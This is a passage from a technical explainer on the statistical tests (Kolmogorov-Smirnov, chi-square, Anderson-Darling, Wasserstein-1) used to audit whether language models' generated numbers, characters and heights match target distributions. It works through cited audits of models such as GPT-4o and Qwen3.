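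The gap remains at stricter levels. For a p-value below 0.0001, the KS test needs 72 or 73 heads, depending on whether the software uses the exact continuous distribution or its large-sample approximation, while the binomial test needs 70. A model that gave heads 70% of the time would fail the binomial test in about 55% of audits but the KS test in only 30 to 38%. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sample KS test with that threshold and 100 outputs for both discrete and continuous targets.

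W. J. Conover published a method for computing exact one-sided p-values for discrete targets in 1972, and Leon Gleser covered the two-sided case in 1985. Arnold and Emerson (2011), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions*, implemented both in an R package. In one of their examples, the target is uniform on 1, 2 and 3, and all three outputs are 1, so D is 2/3. Of the 27 equally likely samples of three, only "all 1s" and "all 3s" have a D this large. The exact p-value is therefore 2/27, or 0.074, while the continuous method gives 0.139.

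By default, their package calculates exact p-values for up to 30 outputs. For larger samples, the auditor can simulate the p-value, as with χ². *The package discretefit* lists another R package, KSgeneral, that provides exact p-values. If the auditor has reference draws instead of a formula, they can use a permutation test, which pools the outputs and the reference draws, repeatedly reassigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and measures how often D is at least as large as the observed value.

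Some categories, such as the months of the year, have an order but no natural starting point. For these, Arnold and Emerson's package includes Watson's U², a statistic related to KS that gives the same result whether the year starts in January or April.

### Treating a discrete target as continuous

Replacing the target itself with a continuous one causes the opposite error, making the test reject too often. Arnold and Emerson gave R's standard KS function a sample containing one 0 and one 1, with a target that gave each value a probability of one half. The sample matches the target exactly, so D should be 0, but the function returned 0.5 because it treated the target as continuous. For each sample value, it compared the target's CDF at that value with the empirical CDF just below it, which is correct only if the target's CDF has no jumps.

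With 1,000 draws from the Poisson distribution with mean 5, a function that made this mistake would reject practically every perfect sample, because the largest jump in the target's CDF is 0.175, above the critical value of about 0.043 at α = 0.05. Replacing the target with a normal curve of the same mean and variance would also fail, because at 5 the normal CDF is 0.5 and the Poisson CDF is 0.616.

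A subtler case comes from Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*. Some sampling methods ask a model to write a random string and then derive a sample from it, so Guo and colleagues tested whether such strings are random. They asked six models for strings of 16 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters (letters, digits, punctuation and the space). Each of five repeats collected 200 strings, or 3,200 characters. They then numbered the characters from 0 to 94, divided by 95, and used a one-sample KS test to compare the results with a continuous uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

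A perfect sampler's outputs would fall on a grid of 95 points (0, 1/95, 2/95 and so on) rather than follow that continuous distribution. At every grid point, the discrete CDF is 1/95, or 0.0105, above the continuous CDF. At 0, for example, the discrete CDF is 1/95 and the continuous CDF is 0. For 3,200 characters, the critical value at α = 0.05 is 0.0240. The grid alone accounts for 0.0105 of this, so a random upward deviation of only 0.0135 leads to a rejection.

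In a large sample, the probability that the empirical CDF rises more than d above the true one at some point is about exp(−2nd²), which is 31% for n = 3,200 and d = 0.0135. This formula again assumes a continuous range of points, and allowing for the 95-point grid lowers the probability to about 26%. Downward deviations add nearly 2 percentage points, so the test would reject a perfect sampler about 28% of the time instead of 5%.

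More data would make this worse, because the critical value shrinks as the sample grows but the excess caused by the grid does not. If the researchers had pooled all 16,000 characters from a model, the critical value would have been 0.0107, and a perfect sampler would have failed about 98% of the time. Beyond about 16,600 characters, the test would reject even a sample in which every character appeared equally often.

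The error does not change Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the characters were not uniform. Their average D ranged from 0.082 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.197 for Grok-4.20. Subtracting the full 0.0105 from the lowest value leaves 0.0715, about three times the critical value, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. The number of different characters each model used independently confirms the conclusion. Kimi-K2.5 used 29 of the 95, and only MiniMax-M2.5 used them all. The probability that a perfect sampler would leave out at least one character in 3,200 draws is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

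However, a model that came closer to uniform could be judged wrongly. The chi-square test avoids this problem. Each character has an expected count of 33.7 in 3,200 draws, so the test doesn't require merging categories or running a simulation. The critical value for 95 categories at α = 0.05 is about 118. A model that used only 29 characters would have a χ² of at least 7,283, even if it used them equally often.

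The chi-square test also detects faults that the KS test would miss. Suppose a model used only every second character in ASCII order, each equally often. Its D against the correct discrete CDF would be only 0.010, so it would usually pass a KS test on 3,200 characters even though it never used half of the alphabet. The same sample would give a χ² of over 3,000.

The KS test is still useful if a later step converts the characters to numbers by their position in the code, because a drift towards high or low positions then matters. The auditor should compare the outputs with the discrete CDF, which is 1/95 at the first character and 2/95 at the second, and simulate the p-value. Alternatively, the auditor can add a random fraction between 0 and 1 to each character's number before dividing by 95. A perfect sampler's outputs are then exactly uniform, so the ordinary KS test is valid.

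## Generated heights: the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a continuous target

Zhao and colleagues collected 1,000 image prompts from each of six models, and each prompt also had to state the person's height. The target was a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation (SD) of 10 cm. The instructions added that about 68% of heights should be between 159 and 179 cm and about 95% between 149 and 189 cm. All six models described people who were slightly too tall on average and far too similar in height. The last three columns come from a rerun on five of the models with height as the only attribute.

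| Model | Mean | SD | D | Mean (height only) | SD (height only) | D (height only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 172.7 | 3.0 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 171.3 | 5.6 | 0.37 | 169.7 | 5.4 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 171.9 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 169.5 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 172.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 171.1 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 172.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 173.3 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 173.0 | 3.9 | 0.52 | 170.5 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
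| Target | 169.0 | 10.0 | – | 169.0 | 10.0 | – |

The excess height has no obvious link with gender. GPT-4o generated 75% men and Llama-4-Scout 97% women, yet their mean heights differ by only 0.2 cm. A better mean also doesn't guarantee a better fit. Qwen3's mean was almost right in the rerun, but its D rose from 0.39 to 0.50 because its heights were even less varied than before. A model that generated 169 cm every time would also have a D of 0.50, because half of the target lies below 169 cm and none of the model's heights would be below it.

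### Calculating D from ten heights

For continuous targets, Zhao and colleagues' standard procedure is a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test against 1,000 reference draws from a numerical library. The calculation is easier to follow with five values in each sample. Suppose a model generates the heights 170, 171, 172, 174 and 176, and the reference draws are 154, 162, 168, 173 and 184. The table lists all ten heights in order, with the share of each sample at or below that height.

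| Height | 154 | 162 | 168 | 170 | 171 | 172 | 173 | 174 | 176 | 184 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference draws | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The largest gap between the two empirical distribution functions is D = 0.6. It occurs between 168 and 170 cm, because three of the five reference draws are below 170 cm and none of the outputs are.

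### Why one table serves every continuous target

The value of D in this example depends only on the order in which outputs and reference draws appear: three reference draws, three outputs, one reference draw, two outputs, one reference draw. Five outputs and five reference draws can appear in 252 different orders. If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, all 252 are equally likely, whatever that distribution is. In 90 of them D is at least 0.6, so the p-value is 90/252, or about 0.36, and even a gap this large is weak evidence that the distributions differ when the samples are so small.

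For the same reason, D stays the same if the auditor converts all the heights to inches or takes their logarithms. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) states the general rule that no monotonic transformation of the samples affects the test.

The one-sample test has the same property. Replacing each output x by F(x), where F is the target's CDF, keeps the outputs in order and turns a perfect sampler's draws into uniform numbers between 0 and 1. Every continuous target therefore reduces to the uniform one. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012), in *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, show this using the gap between the empirical CDF and F. For n draws from a perfect sampler, the variance of that gap where F equals u is u(1 − u)/n, whatever the form of F.

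### The critical value

In a two-sample test both empirical CDFs vary, so their variances add up to u(1 − u)(1/n + 1/m) for n outputs and m reference draws. The typical size of D is therefore proportional to √((n + m)/(nm)). Dividing D by this factor gives a scaled statistic whose distribution hardly depends on n and m once both are large. Andrey Kolmogorov derived its limiting form in 1933. The probability that the scaled statistic exceeds c is

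2·exp(−2c²) − 2·exp(−8c²) + 2·exp(−18c²) − …

At ordinary significance levels only the first term matters. Setting it equal to α and solving for c gives

c(α) = √(−ln(α/2) / 2)

and the test rejects when D exceeds c(α)·√((n + m)/(nm)). For α = 0.01, c is 1.628. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 reference draws, the critical value is 1.628 × √(2,000/1,000,000) = 0.073.

The formula is an approximation, but it is safe to use here. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that the true p-value is never above 2·exp(−2c²) for two samples of equal size with at least 458 values each. They also found that dropping the later terms changes a p-value of 0.05 by less than one part in 50,000.

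All six models have D values well above 0.073. Even DeepSeek's D of 0.37 has a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁹, and its D of 0.21 in the rerun, the lowest in the table, has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹.

### What reference draws cost

If the auditor compares the outputs with the target's formula instead, only the outputs vary by chance, and the critical value is 1.628/√1,000 = 0.051. Using 1,000 reference draws raises the critical value by a factor of √2, as much as discarding half of the model's outputs would.

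This matters for faults smaller than those in the table. Suppose a model's heights have the right spread but are 1.5 cm too tall on average. The largest gap between the model's CDF and the target's is 0.06, which is above the one-sample cut-off but below the two-sample one.

Reference draws are necessary when the target's CDF has no usable formula, for example when the target is the output of a simulation or the heights recorded in a health survey. They aren't needed for a normal distribution, because every statistical library can calculate its CDF. The same is true of the other continuous targets in Zhao and colleagues' audit.

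If the auditor uses reference draws and can generate them easily, 1,000 is too few. With 10,000, the critical value falls to 0.054, and with 100,000 it is 0.052, almost as low as for the one-sample test. A large reference sample also makes it less likely that a borderline model will pass with one random seed and fail with another, as can happen with 1,000 draws. Unequal sample sizes have one theoretical drawback. *Some notes on biasedness* proves that, at some significance levels, the test rejects certain wrong distributions less often than it rejects a perfect sampler.

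### Why GPT-4o's D is higher than its mean and spread imply

The CDF of a normal distribution with GPT-4o's mean and SD would differ most from the target's at about 168 cm, where the target's CDF is 0.46 and the other is 0.06, a gap of 0.40. The wrong mean alone would give a largest gap of 0.15, and the narrow spread alone would give 0.26.

The reported D for GPT-4o is 0.51, while a normal curve with its mean and SD would give 0.40. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, because at the point where the two empirical CDFs would differ most, the gap between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.018 with 1,000 values each. Rounding to whole centimetres would raise the 0.40 only to 0.42. GPT-4o's heights therefore did not follow a normal curve. The other five models also have a higher D than normal curves with their means and SDs would give, with excesses ranging from 0.03 for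 Llama-4-Scout to 0.16 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS.

The models may favour round numbers. Suppose GPT-4o had written 165 cm in 3% of its responses, 170 in 43%, 175 in 51% and 180 in 3%. These hypothetical heights have a mean of 172.7, an SD of 3.0 and a D of 0.51, matching the reported values. The largest gap between the two CDFs is just below 170 cm, where the target's CDF is 0.54 and that of the hypothetical heights is 0.03.

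But a smooth, lopsided distribution would fit nearly as well. If the heights started at 169.7 cm and became exponentially rarer above that, with a mean excess of 3 cm, the mean and SD would again be 172.7 and 3.0 cm, and D would be 0.53. The figures do show a shortage of shorter people, because with this mean and SD, a gap of 0.51 can only come from too few heights below some point between about 169 and 174 cm.

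Qwen3's rerun gives better evidence of clumping. Its heights had a mean of 169.5 and an SD of 1.4, so a D of 0.50 is possible only if almost none of them were below 169. If Qwen3 also wrote whole centimetres, about half or more of its answers must have been exactly 169, because otherwise the mean would have been higher. The favoured number would then be the target mean from the prompt rather than a round number. Zhao and colleagues released their data, so counting how often each height occurs would show whether each model's answers clump.

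### Testing for a bell curve of any mean and spread

An auditor might want to know whether GPT-4o's heights follow some normal curve, even one with the wrong mean or SD. If the auditor estimates the mean and SD from the outputs and then runs a KS test against that curve, the usual critical values are invalid. Because the curve was fitted to the outputs, D is smaller than it would be against a curve fixed in advance. With the standard table, the test would almost never reject outputs that really were normal, and it would also fail to reject many that were not.

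Hubert Lilliefors published corrected tables for this case in 1967, obtained by simulation. Software from SigmaZone uses a scaled cut-off of 1.035 at α = 0.01, compared with 1.628 for a target fixed in advance. For 1,000 outputs, that lowers the critical value from 0.051 to 0.033. The invented multiples of five would fail by either standard, because their D against their own fitted curve is 0.32.

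Drawing a reference sample from the fitted curve does not avoid the problem, because the curve still depends on the outputs. If no table exists for the distribution, the auditor can simulate the p-value. For each simulated dataset, the auditor draws 1,000 values from the fitted curve and must re-estimate the mean and SD from them before calculating D. Zhao and colleagues' test does not have this problem, because the prompt fixed the mean and SD.

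### Rounded heights and ties

People usually give heights in whole centimetres, as did the prompt's example of a woman 165 cm tall. A sample of 1,000 whole numbers contains many ties, which a continuous distribution never produces. Even a perfect sampler that rounded its draws to the nearest centimetre would differ from the unrounded target by up to 0.02, because about 2% of the target lies within half a centimetre on either side of the mean. In a two-sample test with a cut-off of 0.073, this difference raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to roughly 5%.

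If the auditor does not consider rounding a fault, one solution is to round the reference draws in the same way. The target is then discrete, so the standard p-values tend to be too large, which favours passing the model, as it did for counts. *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020) accepts this conservatism when checking a statistical algorithm by testing whole-number ranks.

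Another solution is to add uniform random noise to the outputs, as with the numbered characters. The noise makes the test somewhat less sensitive, but *Weighted Random Sampling over Joins* (2022) notes that this effect shrinks quickly as the number of possible values grows. For heights, the auditor would add a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 cm to each output. A perfect sampler's rounded draws would then match the normal CDF to within 0.0003. A model that wrote only multiples of five would still fail, because half a centimetre of noise cannot fill the 5 cm gaps between its outputs.

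### Spread and tails

The KS test is better at detecting a shifted mean than a wrong spread. A model with the correct mean but an SD of 8 cm instead of 10 would have a largest gap of 0.054, and with 1,000 reference draws it would pass more often than not. The fault is visible in the SD itself, since the standard error for 1,000 normal draws is 10/√2,000 = 0.22 cm, so 8 cm is nine standard errors too low. An auditor who cares about variety in the outputs should therefore test the SD as well.

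The test is weakest in the tails. Suppose a model samples perfectly except that it writes 190 cm for everyone who should be taller. About 1.8% of the target lies above 190 cm, so the gap there is 0.018, far below either cut-off. Yet a perfect sampler would produce about 18 heights above 190 cm in a sample of 1,000, and would produce none with a probability of about 10⁻⁸.

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud trace this weakness to the variance u(1 − u), which is largest in the middle of the distribution and zero at both ends. The largest random gaps therefore occur near the middle, and the critical value must be high enough to allow for them. To correct for this, they divide each gap by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. For the model that stops at 190 cm, the weighted one-sample statistic is 4.27, above their 5% cut-off of 3.44 for 1,000 outputs. Unlike the ordinary scaled cut-off,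 theirs keeps rising slowly with the sample size.

### The Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling tests

The KS test uses only the largest gap, while the Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gaps along the whole range. Many moderate gaps in the same direction can therefore count for more than one large one. For two samples, *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) defines the statistic as the sum of the squared gaps at the distinct values in the combined sample. For the ten heights above, it is 0.84, of which the gap at 168 cm contributes 0.36. Against a known target, the statistic is n times the average squared gap, with each region weighted by its probability under the target, so the test is no better than the KS test in the tails.

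The Anderson-Darling test divides each squared gap by u(1 − u) before averaging. A gap at 190 cm then counts 14 times as much as an equal gap at the mean. MathWorld's *Anderson-Darling Statistic* gives the formula for calculating it against a known target:

A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1)[ln uᵢ + ln(1 − uₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)]

Here u₁ to uₙ are the values of the target's CDF at the outputs, sorted from lowest to highest. An output far into a tail has a u very close to 0 or 1, so one of the logarithms is a large negative number and A² rises sharply. For a perfect sampler A² averages 1, and the critical value at α = 0.01 is about 3.86.

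This extra weight helps more when a model's outputs are too extreme than when extreme outputs are missing. If ten of a model's 1,000 heights were 250 cm and the rest were perfect draws, D would change by at most 0.01, but A² would rise by about 3.5 on average, usually enough to reject the model. The model that stops at 190 cm would add only about 0.16 to A² and would pass.

The two-sample version uses only the order of the values, so a height of 250 cm affects the result no more than one just above the tallest reference draw. This is another reason to use the target's formula when it has one. When the auditor needs reference draws and the heights contain ties, *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) gives a version with the correction that Fritz Scholz and Michael Stephens introduced in 1987.

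In *Comparing Distributions*, Engmann and Cousineau ran the two-sample KS and Anderson-Darling tests on simulated response times, with 16, 32 or 64 values per sample and 10,000 repetitions of each setting. Anderson-Darling detected a shift between the distributions more often than KS did, by up to 36 percentage points. Its advantage was at most about 5 points when only the spread differed.

Part of Anderson-Darling's advantage in this comparison came from an unnecessarily strict KS cut-off. Both tests were supposed to give false alarms 5% of the time, but with 16 values per sample and identical distributions, KS did so only 1.2% of the time and Anderson-Darling 4.7%. (One passage in the paper swaps these figures, but the exact distribution of D confirms that the lower one belongs to KS.) With samples of 16, D can only be a multiple of 1/16. Rejecting at 8/16 or more would have given a false-alarm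 rate of 3.5%, but the simulation apparently rejected only at 9/16 or more. With 1,000 outputs, the possible values of D are much closer together, so this part of the advantage largely disappears.

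## The same outputs measured by the Wasserstein-1 distance

The KS statistic for GPT-4o's heights was 0.51, which is a difference between two shares. The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) is an average length, so unlike the KS statistic, it shows how many centimetres the heights were off.

Imagine moving each output along the number line until the outputs have exactly the target distribution. There are many ways to do this, and W1 is the smallest possible average distance moved. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, describe it as the minimal effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Finding the minimum is a hard computation for data with many dimensions, but on a line there is a shortcut. Vallander (1973), in *Calculation of the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions on the line*, proved that it equals the area between the two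 CDFs:

W1 = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

where F and G are the CDFs of the outputs and the target.

### Calculating W1 from ten heights

The five invented outputs from the KS example were 170, 171, 172, 174 and 176 cm, and the five reference draws were 154, 162, 168, 173 and 184 cm. The gap between the two CDFs is constant from one height to the next, so the area between them is a sum of rectangles.

| Interval (cm) | Gap | Width | Area |
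|---|---|---|---|
| 154–162 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 162–168 | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 168–170 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 170–171 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 171–172 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 172–173 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 173–174 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 174–176 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 176–184 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Total | | | 7.6 |

W1 is therefore 7.6 cm. The gap of 0.6 that set the KS statistic is only 2 cm wide and contributes 1.2 cm to the total.

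When the two samples are the same size, W1 is also the average gap between their sorted values, as *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples* (2025) notes. Sorting pairs the shortest output with the shortest reference draw, the second shortest with the second shortest, and so on. Here the gaps are 16, 9, 4, 1 and 8 cm, which again average 7.6 cm.

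Pairing in order is optimal because crossing pairs never shortens the total distance. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) uses this fact to derive the formula. If 170 went to 184 and 176 went to 173, the moves would total 17 cm. Swapping the destinations reduces this to 11 cm. With 1,000 outputs and 10,000 reference draws, each output pairs with ten consecutive draws.

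### What W1 guarantees about averages

Panaretos and Zemel credit a third definition of W1 to Kantorovich and Rubinstein. W1 is the largest possible difference between a function's average over the outputs and its average over the target, where the function can be any function of height whose slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction. This makes W1 useful to someone who will use the outputs, because it limits the error in any such average.

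For the ten heights, the distance from 175 cm is one function that reaches the maximum. Its average is 2.8 cm for the outputs and 10.4 cm for the reference draws, a difference of 7.6 cm.

Height is a function with slope 1, so the error in the mean cannot exceed W1. In the example, the means are 172.6 and 168.2 cm, an error of 4.4 cm. The error equals W1 when one CDF is never above the other, for instance when a model gets the shape of the distribution right but its heights are all too large by the same amount.

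The same bound applies to many calculations that use the outputs. Suppose a clothing company uses generated heights to estimate how much cloth it needs, and each extra centimetre of height adds at most 2 cm of cloth. If W1 is 6 cm, the average estimate per coat is off by at most 12 cm. This guarantee doesn't cover the share of people above 190 cm, because that share depends on a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 190 cm. It doesn't cover the variance either, because the slope of x² has no limit.

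### The six models' heights in centimetres

Zhao and colleagues reported the mean, standard deviation and D of each model's heights but not W1, which can be estimated by treating the heights as normal. A person z standard deviations above the mean is 169 + 10z cm tall under the target and 172.7 + 3z cm tall in GPT-4o's version. The gap between them is 3.7 − 7z cm, and W1 is the average of its absolute value, about 6.3 cm.

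The 3.7 cm shift alone would give a W1 of 3.7 cm, and the narrow spread alone would give 5.6 cm. The combined W1 is smaller than their sum because the two errors partly cancel for tall people. The narrow spread makes them too short, and the shift makes them taller.

| Model | Error in the mean (cm) | D | Estimated W1 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.3 | 0.37 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 0.39 | 5.4 |
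| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0 | 0.52 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 0.51 | 6.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 3.5 | 0.53 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5 | 0.61 | 7.8 |

A model that output 169 cm every time would have a W1 of 8.0 cm, so Llama-3.3's heights were hardly better than a constant. GPT-OSS, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout have almost the same D, but their estimated W1 distances differ by up to 1.4 cm.

GPT-4o's heights did not follow a normal curve, but this affects W1 less than D. The invented heights at multiples of five, which match the reported mean, standard deviation and D, have a W1 of 6.8 cm. The lopsided curve that starts at 169.7 cm has a W1 of 6.3 cm.

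### Survey answers: how far the errors move

W1 also works for discrete targets if the values are ordered and the auditor assigns distances between them. Suppose answers to a survey question run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and two models each simulate 1,000 respondents.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | χ² | D | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | – | – | – |
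| Model A | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 300 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 5% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Model A has four times the χ² of model B and twice the total variation distance (0.20 against 0.10), but a smaller W1. Its errors are all between neighbouring answers, and the average is still 3. Model B shifts fewer answers, but it shifts them from the disagreeing side to the agreeing side, which raises the average to 3.3. Model A is therefore the better choice for estimating average opinion, but not for studying polarisation.

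The result depends on treating each step as one unit. If "strongly agree" is much further from "agree" than "agree" is from "neutral", the auditor should use different spacing. For unordered categories such as coat colours, the only neutral choice is to put every pair at distance 1, and W1 is then the total variation distance. On a scale with equal steps of 1, W1 is at least the total variation distance and at most that distance times the length of the scale, by two inequalities that Panaretos and Zemel list. With a total variation distance of 0.10 on this survey scale, W1 could be from 0.10 to 0.40.

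### The noise floor

The noise floor, which is the average W1 of a perfect sampler at a given sample size, follows from the variance of the empirical CDF. At a point x, the share of n outputs at or below x has a standard deviation of √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), where F is now the target's CDF. The average absolute size of a normal deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up these average gaps along the line gives

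noise floor ≈ √(2/π) · ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx / √n

For a uniform target between 0 and 1, the integral is π/8, or 0.393, so the floor for 1,000 outputs is 0.010. For a standard normal target, the integral is about 1.61 and the floor is 0.041. For heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the floor is ten times as large, or 0.41 cm, far below the six models' distances of 4.0 to 7.8 cm. Halving the floor takes four times as many outputs.

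If the auditor compares the outputs with an equal number of reference draws instead of with the formula, both samples contribute noise, so the floor rises by a factor of √2, to 0.014 for the uniform target and 0.058 for the normal one.

Zhao and colleagues give the formula for W1 against the target's CDF, but they seem to have computed their published values against reference draws. One of their targets is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers 1 has a W1 of exactly 0.30 from that target, yet five of the eleven models have a W1 of 0.32 with independent requests. Most likely these models always answered 1, and about 68% of the reference draws happened to be 1s. This would also explain why, in batch generation, GPT-OSS passed the chi-square test and DeepSeek failed it, although both had a W1 of 0.02. If 70% of GPT-OSS's answers and 66% of DeepSeek's were 1s, both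 shares would be equally far from 68%, but only DeepSeek's would be far enough from the exact 70% that the chi-square test uses to fail.

The higher floor is therefore the right comparison for the published values. The table shows five batches that passed the KS test at α = 0.01, next to the average distance for a perfect sampler with 1,000 outputs and 1,000 reference draws.

| Model | Target | W1 | Perfect sampler |
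|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o | Standard normal | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard normal | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4o | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | Laplace, scale 1 | 0.32 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o's numbers for the uniform distribution are within the range expected by chance, since a perfect sampler would do worse about one time in seven. Its numbers for the normal distribution are more doubtful, because a perfect sampler's distance would exceed 0.10 only about 4% of the time. On Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, GPT-4o did about as well as a perfect sampler. On the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, its distance was more than three times the floor, although it passed the KS test there too.

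An auditor should not subtract the floor from every measured distance. When a model's CDF is clearly above or below the target's nearly everywhere, random errors make the gap larger in some places and smaller in others, and they mostly cancel in the total. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the difference between the average measured distance and the true one is then negligible compared with the random variation. Subtracting 0.41 cm from GPT-4o's 6.3 cm would therefore understate its distance from the target. The same review shows that the standard deviation of the measured distance from sample to sample is at most that of the outputs divided by √n. For GPT-4o's heights, measured against the formula, this bound is 3.0/√1,000, or about 0.1 cm.

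### More samples should not increase the distance

Zhao and colleagues also measured W1 for two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, at sample sizes from 50 to 2,000. They report that W1 drifted upwards as the sample grew, even when the requests were independent, and conclude that larger samples expose a larger mismatch.

For independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected W1 cannot rise with the sample size. The empirical CDF of 1,001 outputs is the average of the 1,001 CDFs obtained by leaving out one output at a time. The distance from an average to the target is at most the average of the separate distances, so 1,001 outputs are expected to be at least as close to the target as 1,000. A larger sample makes a fixed mismatch easier to detect, so the p-values fall, but an upward drift in W1 must come from chance, a few extreme outputs, or a change in the model's answers during the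 experiment. In batch generation the draws are not independent, and the expected distance can grow as the response gets longer.

### Testing with W1

A KS test can use one table of critical values for every continuous target, but W1 has no such table because its noise floor depends on the target. At the same sample size, the noise floor is 0.010 for one target and 0.041 for another. *Central Limit Theorems for the Wasserstein Distance*, by del Barrio, Giné and Matrán, describes how W1 varies for large samples from a perfect sampler and shows that this variation depends on the target's whole CDF. If the target has a formula, the auditor can simulate the p-value, as with χ².

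For comparisons with reference draws, Ramdas and colleagues point to permutation tests and the bootstrap, another resampling method. They add that analysts have sometimes avoided such tests because of the computing they need, which is no longer much of an obstacle. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran and Schreuder, 2025) gives a permutation version for outputs made of several numbers. For single numbers, the test works like the permutation test for discrete targets, except that the auditor computes W1 instead of D for each shuffle of the pooled values. Because the real grouping counts as one of the shuffles, the false-alarm rate is at most α at any sample size.

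For the ten heights, 68 of the 252 possible splits have a W1 of at least 7.6 cm. The p-value is therefore 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the KS test.

Guo and colleagues say that W1 is more sensitive than D to small systematic biases, and for bell-shaped targets a permutation test based on W1 is likewise more sensitive than the KS test. With 1,000 outputs and 1,000 reference draws at α = 0.01, if a model's heights are all 1.5 cm too tall, the W1 test rejects them about three quarters of the time, compared with about half for the KS test. If the mean is right but the standard deviation is 8 cm instead of 10, the W1 test nearly always rejects the model, while the KS test rejects it less than half the time. The advantage shrinks and can reverse for targets with heavy tails, because a few extreme draws make W1 vary a great deal between samples even when the model is perfect.

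Guo and colleagues report D and W1 without converting them to p-values because they want to compare how far different prompting methods are from the target. In their benchmark, Abaskohi and colleagues instead report how many standard deviations W1 is above its average across shuffles.

### When the KS test and W1 disagree

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their audit at different temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random. At their usual temperature of 1.0, GPT-4o's batch of standard normal numbers passed the KS test and had a W1 of 0.10. At 0.2 it failed, with a W1 of 0.16. At 1.2 it passed again, but its W1 was 1.9, more than twice the 0.80 that a model would get by answering 0 every time.

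The area between two CDFs is at most the greatest gap between them multiplied by the width of the range. To pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with 1,000 outputs and 1,000 reference draws, the greatest gap had to be at most about 0.073. Since the area was 1.9, the values must have covered a range of at least 1.9/0.073, or about 26. A thousand perfect draws from this target usually cover a range of about 6.5, so at least one output was far outside the target's usual range.

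One stray value near 1,900, such as 1.900 with its decimal point missing, would be enough. It would add 1.9 to W1 but change D by only 0.001. Nineteen values near 100 would have the same effect on W1 and change D by about 0.02. Damaged numbers are a plausible cause, because at this temperature GPT-4o's responses for three other targets were too garbled for the researchers to read any usable samples.

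Whether the passing test result or the Wasserstein-1 distance is more useful depends on how the generated numbers will be used. One stray value in 1,000 hardly affects a histogram, but it would shift the average from about 0 to about 1.9.

A permutation test based on W1 would not detect a single stray value either. Every shuffle puts the 1,900 in one group or the other, so W1 is about 1.9 each time and the observed W1 is not unusual. With nineteen values near 100, the test would reject the model, because a shuffle would almost never put all nineteen in the same group. A p-value simulated from the target's formula would be tiny in both cases, since a perfect sampler would never produce a value of 100 or more.

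The KS test can also be stricter than W1. Suppose one model samples heights perfectly but rounds them to the nearest 5 cm, and another makes everyone 1.25 cm too tall. Both have a W1 of 1.25 cm. Rounding creates jumps in the CDF that raise D to about 0.10, so the first model would nearly always fail the KS test with 1,000 reference draws. The second has a D of 0.05 and would pass more often than not, even though it is the only one that gets the average height wrong.

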